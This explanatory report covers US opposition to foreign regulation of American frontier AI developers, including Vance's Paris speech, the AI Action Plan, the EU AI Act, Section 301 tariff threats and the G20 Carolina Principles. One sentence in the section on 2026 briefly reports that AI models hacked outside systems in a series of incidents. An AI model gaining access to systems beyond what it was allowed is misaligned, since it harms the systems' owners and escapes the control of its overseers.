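# US government opposition to foreign regulation of American frontier AI companies

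## What the US position says and which foreign rules it concerns

Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their headquarters in the United States. People all over the world use their models, and a number of governments have written or are considering rules for them. Since February 2025 the US government has opposed burdensome foreign rules for these models. Vice President JD Vance set out the position at a summit in Paris that month, and the White House returned to the subject in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. US officials have since pressed the position through tariff threats and diplomacy, including the non-binding Carolina Principles that G20 ministers adopted in September 2026. The rules in dispute come mainly from the European Union (EU), but the position is general and also concerns states with smaller markets and no leading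 developer of their own, from Canada and South Korea to Malaysia.

### How a state regulates a company in another country

France, alone or through the EU, can decide what anyone may sell to people in France, even though it has no authority over an office in San Francisco. Similarly, a Japanese carmaker that wants American customers builds cars that meet American safety standards, although US regulators have no power over Japan. Rules on software and AI work the same way. A foreign company can meet a country's conditions everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or stay out of it. If the company sells there and ignores the conditions, the state can fine it, pursue its local subsidiary and revenue, and eventually order the product off the market.

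The threat of losing access to a market depends on how valuable that market is. The EU has about 450 million people, and few companies will give up that market. Many find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules worldwide than to run two versions of a product, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels effect. If a country of ten million passes the same law, a company may leave instead of complying.

A developer trains an AI model once, at great expense, and then offers it internationally. A foreign rule about training data or model testing therefore affects the work engineers do in California, while a rule about how a service handles complaints from users in France does not. The American concern that a condition for selling a model in Europe can become a condition for developing it in the United States has some merit, though how much depends on the rule.

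### Four kinds of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models directly. It applies to any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for models that can do many tasks and that other companies use to build their own systems. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and show it to regulators on request, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft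 and tampering. Developers do not need a licence before releasing a model. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on sale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has since changed the timetable for other parts of the Act.

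The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, search engines, social networks or similar services are so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and China's ByteDance. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

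The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and the wider social risks of online services. Platforms must let users report illegal material and explain why they remove posts. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, act on them, and pay for an outside audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA does not regulate how AI models are trained, but a very large platform's duties can cover a chatbot inside it.

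Digital services taxes are national taxes on large technology companies' revenue from users in the country. France charges 3% and Britain 2%. Both taxes apply only above revenue thresholds, which mostly foreign companies cross. The taxes don't set rules for how companies behave, and the amount a company owes doesn't depend on how safe its products are.

All four sets of rules apply to Google, which trains frontier models, runs platforms covered by the DMA and the DSA, and pays digital services taxes. Anthropic runs no large platform, so the AI Act is what matters for companies like it. American officials often blur this distinction by speaking of foreign rules on "US tech companies" in general, as Vance did in Paris.

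### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, hosted by France and India. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by saying that he had come to talk not about AI safety, the title of an earlier conference in the series, but about "AI opportunity". He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard and the US the preferred partner of other countries; excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must stay free of ideological bias; and AI policy would favour American workers.

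The speech's central claim is about growth. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks. He expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half probably going to the United States, and he credited the country's "open regulatory environment". The investment figure is weak evidence for that explanation, and Vance himself listed other American advantages in the same speech, including chip design and leading algorithms.

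Vance's examples of "ideological bias" were image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and First World War soldiers as women. He promised that AI systems developed in America would never restrict citizens' free speech, a promise that concerns American developers more than foreign governments. He connected the issue to foreign law by accusing the DSA of making companies police "so-called misinformation".

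He made two arguments about small firms. He said the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), burdens them with endless compliance bills, and that some have blocked European users altogether to avoid it. He also questioned the motives of those who ask most aggressively for safety regulation. He said they are very often companies that already lead the market, and that governments should ask whom such rules really benefit.

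The only foreign laws he named were the DSA and the GDPR. He never mentioned the AI Act, possibly because its duties for general-purpose models were still six months away. In his most threatening and vaguest passage, he cited reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies with international footprints, and said, "America cannot and will not accept that."

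Vance offered partnership in return. He said the United States did not want to go it alone, and that other countries could follow its regulatory model "if it makes sense for your nations". He left room for international rules, asking for regimes that foster AI and do not strangle it, and he wanted allies to help keep American chips and models away from authoritarian governments. Near the end he added that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he did not say which concerns remained or which government should deal with them. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary, described the speech as a rejection of European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should be free to try things without asking first. That description captures the tone well but slightly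 overstates the content, given the caveat about safety and the openness to international rules.

The US also did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations signed, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain did not sign either. The statement created no legal duties, so the refusal mattered as a signal. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, wrote that Vance refused to sign and that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". In the transcript, Vance uses that phrase when he promises that nobody will turn American AI into a tool for such censorship. He criticizes European content rules in a separate passage, and more mildly.

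European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the European answer at the summit in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, though her prepared text does not mention Vance. She disputed that Europe had lost the race and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. She said little about the AI Act, mostly defending it as more convenient to have one set of safety rules for 450 million people than 27 national ones. She added that safety is in the interest of business, then promised to cut red tape. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, described the EU as trying to shed its reputation as more of a regulator than an innovator. Vance and von der Leyen were closer on growth than the news coverage of a transatlantic rift suggested, but they differed on whether growth is compatible with a binding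 safety law.

### The AI Action Plan

Five months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The last of its three "pillars" deals with the rest of the world and starts with exports. The plan argues that the US should sell its full range of AI technology, from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance, because countries that cannot buy it will turn to rivals.

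The short passage on regulation, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN (which coordinates internet addresses) as bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. The White House writes that it supports cooperation among like-minded nations. It objects that too many of these efforts have called for "burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that do not fit American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

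The only instruction that follows is for the Departments of State and Commerce to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The passage objects to what international bodies propose, not to any other country's national law, and the pillar never mentions the AI Act or the EU. It is therefore not an official demand that Europe repeal its AI rules, although the phrase "burdensome regulations" fits the complaint in Vance's speech. Two of the passage's three complaints have nothing to do with China, and Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argues that, despite the heading, burdensome rules and codes of conduct bother the administration more than Chinese influence does.

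In the rest of the pillar, the White House supports some rules, including rules abroad. It wants allies to adopt American export controls on sensitive technology. If they supply what the US withholds, it proposes using "secondary tariffs" and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The pillar mentions tariffs only here, as a way to get other countries to restrict exports more. On biosecurity, the White House wants research institutions with federal funding to order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It wants this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation, and says it will be essential to work with allies to ensure international adoption. It also recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers to evaluate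 frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Which reasons apply to safety rules for frontier models

Together, the speech and the plan give four reasons against foreign rules: harm to innovation, competition with China, free speech, and unfair treatment of American companies. These reasons were mostly aimed at platform and privacy law, and some apply much more than others to safety rules for frontier models.

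The argument that regulation hinders innovation applies directly here, because tests, documentation and incident reports cost money and staff time and could delay a release. The size of this burden is unclear, and neither Vance nor the third pillar estimated it. The argument that regulation hurts small firms is weaker here than it is for the GDPR, because the AI Act's safety duties begin at a scale of training that small firms can rarely afford. Vance's suspicion of market leaders is more relevant, because some frontier developers have asked for regulation, and a rule that a rich company can easily absorb may keep out a poorer one that is just reaching the threshold.

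Competition with China is a good reason not to slow only American developers. It is a weaker reason to oppose conditions of sale in Europe, because a Chinese company that sells a model there has the same duties. The argument is somewhat stronger if enforcement is uneven. Regulators can easily collect a fine from Google, which has offices and revenue across Europe, but would struggle to collect one from a foreign laboratory that puts a model online for anyone to download.

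The free speech objection hardly applies to these duties. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not restrict what anyone may say. The one possible exception is harmful manipulation, which the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties lists among the risks developers should assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. A regulator could stretch that term to cover political speech, but the objection would then apply only to that category of risk.

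The US tariff threats rely mainly on the claim that EU rules discriminate against US companies, and they chiefly target platform rules and digital taxes. The AI Act's safety threshold is an amount of computation, regardless of a company's nationality. It applies mainly to American companies because they train most of the largest models. As with the DMA, people dispute whether this is discrimination or a side effect of American success. The DMA's thresholds measure a company's commercial size, whereas the AI Act uses computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do, which is a more natural thing for a safety rule to measure.

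### What Washington asked of the same companies in 2026

Sixteen months after Paris, the US government began to ask frontier developers for some of the things that European law requires. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that none of this authorises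 mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May. An earlier version had a much longer review window, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Cameron (2026) described the order as a sharp change of course in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. That seems right about the tone but overstated about the substance, since the Action Plan had already recommended government evaluation of frontier models a year earlier. In early July, Stan reported, citing the Financial Times, that the US government was in talks with AI companies on voluntary standards. These would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who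 gets access to them in the US and abroad.

AI models then hacked outside systems in a series of incidents, and some developers called for a slowdown. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The controls include protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee the effort, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White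 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted this with the fines of up to 3% of turnover that the same companies risk in the EU.

US and European policies now overlap a good deal in substance. Both want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, keep them under control and allow outside scrutiny. After the September meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", which is close to what von der Leyen had said in Paris. The American measures differ in that they are voluntary, the order covers only cyber capabilities, and the outside party is a US agency or an auditor who works with the company.

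The administration's own words suggest that it objects to compulsory oversight, whether American or foreign, but not to all oversight. Trump opened the June order by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and he ruled out licensing by his own agencies. He applied the same principle to American states. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a law firm's note to clients, connects the June order with a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Asked about the accord, he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. His administration's request that other governments not bind American companies is at least consistent with its refusal to bind them itself.

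The answer has two gaps. First, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are compulsory, but they involve no licence or preclearance either, so Europe does not require what Trump ruled out at home. Second, the voluntary scheme in the June order gives the NSA and other US agencies a way to see a model early and a part in choosing who sees it next, but it provides nothing comparable for allied governments whose hospitals and banks will run on the same model. The administration has not explained whether those governments may ask for the same access. On that point, the US does seem to be objecting to oversight by others. The September accord could settle the matter, because its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress did that, the US would have binding duties of its own and could no longer oppose Europe's merely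 for being binding.

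## Tariff threats and trade investigations

Since February 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly threatened tariffs over foreign rules and taxes on American technology companies. The usual legal basis is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalise foreign practices that it finds unfair to American commerce. In the main threats up to December 2026, Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained about platform rules, antitrust fines and digital taxes, but neither named the EU's AI Act.

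### How a Section 301 case works

Any interested person, such as a company or trade association, can petition USTR to open a case, or USTR can open one itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). USTR has 45 days after receiving a petition to decide whether to investigate. When it opens a case, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, ask the foreign government for consultations and invite public comments. It holds a hearing if someone requests one. An interagency committee reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and USTR normally has 12 months to reach a decision.

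If a foreign practice violates a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens US commerce, USTR must act. If the practice is only "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce, USTR can choose whether to act. A case against digital rules would probably rely on this looser test. "Commerce" includes services and investment, so a rule about app stores qualifies. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international obligation, as long as it is unfair in some other way, according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, a June 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of the EU's digital laws. A practice is discriminatory if it treats American goods, services or investment worse than the foreign country's own or those of another country. USTR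 does not have to prove "material injury", as it would under some other trade laws.

The Office of the US Trade Representative, rather than a neutral panel, decides whether a foreign government's conduct meets the Section 301 test, though that government can argue its side. Between 1995 and 2017, the US mostly used Section 301 to prepare cases for the World Trade Organization, where independent panels decided them.

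If USTR finds against the other country, it can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions, impose fees or restrictions on the country's services, or sign an agreement in which that country's government ends the practice or pays compensation. The penalties can fall on industries outside the dispute. In *Trump Threatens the EU With Huge Retaliatory Tariffs* (Feng 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, trade consultant Yan Guangpu calls this the most damaging feature of Section 301. European exporters with no connection to technology could face tariffs over the regulation of Google. The measures end after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue them.

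### Why Section 301 became the main tariff law

Trump imposed his largest tariffs by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which was faster because it required no investigation. The Supreme Court ruled these tariffs unlawful in February 2026. Within hours, Trump ordered a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under another law, Section 122, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days.

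USTR used the 150 days to run two Section 301 cases, both opened in March. One accused 16 economies of building too much industrial capacity, and the other accused 60 economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Both include the EU. Officials presented both as ways to rebuild the tariffs the court had struck down, according to the law firm Covington's client note *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). In the forced-labour case, USTR took 82 days to find against all 60 economies. Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on 24 July, hours after USTR made them final.

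The ruling means Trump can no longer start collecting a tariff over a digital law within days of announcing it, as he could in 2025. He now needs a notice, a comment period and a finding, which takes months. The procedure may not offer much protection beyond the delay, given that USTR found against every economy it investigated for forced labour. Section 301 also sets no maximum tariff rate. Tariffs imposed under it could be vulnerable in court, since Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that importers have already begun to challenge the July tariffs.

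### The threats from February 2025 to July 2026

| Date | Threat or action | Foreign rules at issue | AI Act named? | Penalty by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Presidential memorandum on foreign fines and taxes | DMA, DSA, digital services taxes | No | None |
| July 2025 | Section 301 case against Brazil | Digital trade and payments, plus five other subjects | No | 25% tariff with exemptions |
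| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, digital services and digital markets laws generally | No | None |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 case against the EU | Antitrust fines | No | None |
| December 2025 | USTR threatens fees and restrictions on European service companies | EU "lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" | No | None |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens 100% tariffs | Digital services taxes | No | None |
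| July 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 case against the EU | DMA fine on Google and earlier fines | No | None |

The memorandum came ten days after Vance's speech in Paris. Steptoe, another law firm, writes in *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* that it directed USTR to scrutinise the DMA and DSA together with digital services taxes, and that the taxes are subject to ongoing Section 301 investigations. The claim about ongoing investigations seems to be wrong, or at least out of date. The Congressional Research Service lists none among the cases opened since 2025, and says only that the administration has considered opening new ones or reviving old ones. In the old cases, from Trump's first term, USTR investigated digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions and found that several, including those of Italy, Turkey and India, discriminated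 against American companies. It then suspended the tariffs to allow time for talks on an international tax agreement, from which the US withdrew in 2025.

Brazil is the only country in the table that has been penalised. USTR opened the case on 15 July 2025 at Trump's direction and finalised a 25% tariff exactly a year later. It is unclear how much of the tariff concerns digital policy, because the case also covered preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The case did not cover AI regulation, even though Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024. Aircraft, medicines and some farm products are exempt. Other Brazilian goods can also face the forced-labour tariff, for a total of 37.5%. In November 2026 USTR asked for comments on changing the tariff.

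In late August 2025 Trump widened the threat to every country with digital taxes or rules. He wrote that such measures "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and that they let China's largest technology companies off completely. ITIF (2026) quotes these words with approval. The claim about Chinese companies is untrue of the EU, where the DMA applies to ByteDance and the DSA's strictest duties apply to TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. Trump said he would add tariffs and restrict exports of American chips if countries kept their rules, but no such chip restriction followed. The chip threat is the only one in the table that bears directly on AI, since a country without advanced chips will struggle to train or run large models. It also fits badly with the AI Action Plan, which had pushed for chip exports a month earlier.

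On 5 September Trump threatened a Section 301 case over a $3.5 billion fine on Google (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The Commission had imposed the fine under ordinary antitrust law, which is much older than the DMA.

USTR made the most specific threat in a social media post on 16 December 2025. It complained of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" without naming a particular law. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) reported that USTR also listed European companies that do well in the American market, including SAP, Spotify, DHL and Mistral AI. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quotes the post as saying that US law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Mistral, a French company, is Europe's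 best-known developer of large AI models, so Washington was prepared to retaliate against a European AI company in a dispute that was not about AI rules.

The post ended by warning that the US would treat other countries that copied the EU the same way. Britain and Japan have done so at least in part, by passing competition laws for large platforms that share features with the DMA, and ITIF's June report describes proposals in Brazil and South Korea. This warning may matter more to a smaller state than the threat to Brussels, because its exporters depend on the US and it has less power to retaliate.

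Greer said in April 2026 that he wanted the threats to produce results, and that he did not want a case "to have tariffs just for tariffs' sake" (The Korea Times, 2026). He gave the example of France, which had not gone ahead with a proposal to raise its digital services tax to 6%. "We've helped prevent that," he said. This is Greer's account of why France held back, but it suggests that he counts a threat as a success even if it is never carried out.

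The June 2026 threats concerned only taxes. On 15 June, before a G7 summit in France, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax. On 26 June he extended this to "any and all Goods" from any country that imposes such a tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would apply immediately and override any trade deal. It is unclear whether he meant the dozen or more countries that already had such taxes, since he referred to European countries about to introduce one and wrote "if they proceed". It is also unclear which law he would have used, since IEEPA was no longer available, Section 122 allows at most 15%, and Section 301 requires an investigation. Reviving one of the suspended cases from his first term would probably have been quickest. Neither Covington's August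 list of Section 301 actions nor the Congressional Research Service's November list includes such a tariff.

### The Google fine and the case that USTR has not opened

*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026) reported that members of Congress had asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, under the DMA. It found that Google ranked its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services above rivals' in search results and kept app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to change both practices or face further fines.

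Greer responded the same day. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he calculated that the EU's fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, and he described two other recent DMA decisions as forced technology transfer. He said he wanted to settle the dispute through dialogue, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire."

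Trump went further on 24 July, announcing an immediate Section 301 investigation "into the practice of 'ROBBING' American Companies" and predicting that the EU would face a substantial tariff and that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He mentioned fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon.

Trump wrote that his post should serve as notice of the investigation, but under the statute only a notice in the Federal Register opens one. USTR does not seem to have published such a notice. The Congressional Research Service's list of cases, updated on 2 November, shows six opened since 2025, none of which concerns the EU's digital rules. In August, Covington described the case as one USTR "may" open. The press releases that USTR (2026) issued in November cover Brazil and excess capacity, but not European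 digital law. By contrast, when USTR opened a case on German drug prices in June, it requested consultations with Germany, asked for written comments by 10 August and scheduled a hearing for 22 September.

In early December 2026, the European digital case was still only an announcement. It had no official scope, so it was unclear whether it would cover only the DMA fines or also the DSA, digital taxes and the AI Act. If USTR had opened the case on the day of Trump's post and worked as fast as it did on forced labour, new tariffs would have taken effect around 5 December.

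One possible reason for the delay is the EU–US trade deal of July 2025, which caps tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. The EU did not retaliate against the forced-labour tariffs because they stayed under that cap, according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026). On 25 November USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in the excess-capacity case, with comments due on 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). USTR had indicated earlier that the combined rates would respect existing deals. A further tariff over digital rules would probably break the cap and give the EU a reason to retaliate. Greer may also prefer to keep the threat in reserve. Congress could make the threat harder to carry out. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has promised to use every available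 means to end what he calls Trump's tariff chaos (Feng, *The Trump Administration Wields the Section 301 Tariff Stick Again*, 2026).

### Whether the platform rules discriminate

The American complaint depends heavily on the claim that the rules are "discriminatory", and ITIF's June report makes the fullest case for that claim. Five of the seven gatekeepers under the DMA are American, and American companies run nearly all the services the law covers. A company becomes a gatekeeper if it has either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and also has a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. After Trump's July announcement, ITIF called these thresholds "reverse-engineered", meaning that legislators chose them to catch American companies.

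ITIF counts Booking.com as the only gatekeeper based in the EU. Its headquarters are in Amsterdam, but its parent company is American. American companies therefore own six of the seven gatekeepers, and none is European-owned.

The Commission and European diplomats reply that the rules apply to all companies alike. Greer says every European ambassador makes this argument to him. In a transcript in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), he answers that the rules apply equally only to companies above a certain size with "business models that happen to track U.S. company business models". He adds that the Commission has begun to discuss the DMA with the US for the first time.

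Even a fair law about very large platforms would apply mostly to American companies, because they own most of those platforms. The number of American gatekeepers therefore cannot show whether Europe discriminated deliberately. Better evidence would be a European company that has similar power over its business customers but is excluded by the law's criteria. Without such an example, the charge of deliberate discrimination is plausible but unproven. The list also includes ByteDance, a Chinese company, which counts against the idea that the thresholds single out American companies.

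ITIF also objects to the DMA because it bans certain conduct without requiring proof that a company dominates its market or has harmed anyone, and because companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the conduct benefits consumers. This is an argument that the law is unreasonable, which would be enough under Section 301, so the EU's reply about equal treatment of companies from all countries would not protect it from a tariff even if true. USTR's earlier cases on digital taxes are also discouraging for the EU, since those taxes applied to companies of any nationality above a revenue threshold.

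ITIF treats Section 301 as a last resort and prefers a negotiated solution. It warns that blanket tariffs would hurt American producers and suggests narrower measures, such as taxes on particular EU companies or tariffs on luxury goods.

### How much of the argument applies to the AI Act

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) similarly argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs. She cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably passed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, of which seven are American and one is European. American companies also supply many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as police software, and US chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

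Her figures show a large share but not a disproportionate one, since companies that supply nearly all of a product will naturally bear nearly all the costs of regulating it. The list of developers also looks less protectionist than the list of gatekeepers. Five of the 12 are not American, and a European developer, presumably Mistral, meets the threshold, though a law written to protect Europe's industry would more likely have spared it.

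Nagrath argues that Chinese companies have an advantage because they sell so little in Europe. Their chatbots have 0.03% of European traffic, so they can spend more on innovation and on other markets. But a developer has to test and document a model once, however many European users it has, so the same duties would cost a Chinese company that entered the EU more per customer. The advantage she describes comes from staying out of the European market, which American companies can also do.

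Her point about fines is stronger. The Act bases its maximum fines on turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected $13 billion a year from AI. She cites the Act's highest ceiling, 7%, which would be almost $20 billion, but that ceiling is for banned uses such as social scoring. The limit for breaches of the model duties is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's projected AI revenue. This is still a very large penalty for one line of business, particularly because the $13 billion includes computing infrastructure that the Act does not regulate. Any diversified company has this problem, but it is much smaller for OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn most of their money from AI.

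Nagrath does not estimate the cost of compliance itself. Steptoe estimates that complying with the platform laws costs American companies up to $50 billion a year, but it assumes that they spend 2% of their global revenue on compliance. Neither source can show how burdensome the AI Act's duties for AI models are.

The discrimination argument is therefore considerably weaker against the AI Act than against the DMA. USTR could still use Section 301 against the Act by calling it unreasonable instead of discriminatory. The threats so far may also have left out the Act because of timing. The DMA became law in 2022, but Trump threatened Section 301 cases against the EU in September 2025 and July 2026, each time within days of a fine on Google. The Commission had no power to fine a developer over a general-purpose model until after the July 2026 threat. The first such fine on an American company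 would be a much better test of whether Washington treats AI safety rules differently from platform rules.

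## Pressure through summits, the G20 and direct talks

The US usually threatens tariffs after a government has passed a rule, and often after it has imposed a fine. Diplomacy can work earlier, by persuading a government such as Canada's or Indonesia's not to draft an AI law, which would leave USTR with nothing to investigate under Section 301 and no tariff to defend in court. The US made its main attempt so far on 1 and 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where it hosted innovation ministers from the G20, a forum of large economies that also includes the EU and the African Union.

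### What the White House asked for

The country that holds the G20's yearly presidency has the most influence over its agenda. The US boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia played central roles in shaping the digital agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The US took over the presidency that December and cut the agenda to three priorities: removing regulatory burdens, securing energy supply chains, and leading in AI and other emerging technologies (Ventura, 2026, *G20 Leaders Are Headed to Miami*).

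Before the ministers met, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to regulate AI development, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, hosted the meeting with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kratsios told delegates that countries adopting the proposed "Carolina Principles" would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". He argued that governments have dealt with new technologies before and should not treat each one as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

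Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, pointed out that Washington was asking other countries not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. This is a sensible target for anyone who wants less regulation, because a parliament can pass an AI law and then neglect it, but an agency with its own staff and budget will keep looking for problems to solve.

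Technology executives took part in the meeting, which is unusual for an intergovernmental event. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang appeared with Lutnick, and the organisers scheduled Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to speak by video. Elon Musk complained that EU policy "inhibits progress". Huang advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, represented the EU. Japan sent its trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, according to RYT9's *G20 Agrees on Principles to Promote AI Innovation*.

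Canada sent a more junior politician, Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to the industry minister. The government said beforehand that its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The day after the meeting, AI Minister Evan Solomon said Canada would protect Canadians "on our own terms" and would go ahead with its privacy and online harms bills, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*. Neither bill is mainly about frontier models, so his statement was less of a confrontation over AI safety rules than it sounds.

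### What the ministers adopted

The ministers adopted two texts on 2 September, the four-page *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* and a longer G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026). Both differ from what US officials had asked for.

| What US officials wanted | What the ministers adopted |
| --- | --- |
| No new organisations to oversee AI | No mention of new regulators, for or against |
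| "Reserve" new regulation for novel considerations | "Focus" new regulation on novel considerations that existing law "cannot adequately address" |
| Reliance on rules for earlier technologies | Existing sector rules, "where appropriate" |
| Countries adopt the Carolina Principles | Ministers "aim to build our own sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the Principles |
| Freedom to train AI on copyrighted works as "fair use" | Each member's own legal processes decide |

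Neither text includes the request about new oversight bodies that the White House had announced in advance. Several news reports missed this. A Bloomberg story in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, described the document as calling on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies, and TechRepublic (2026) ran the headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. The reporters may have relied on the White House briefing or an earlier draft.

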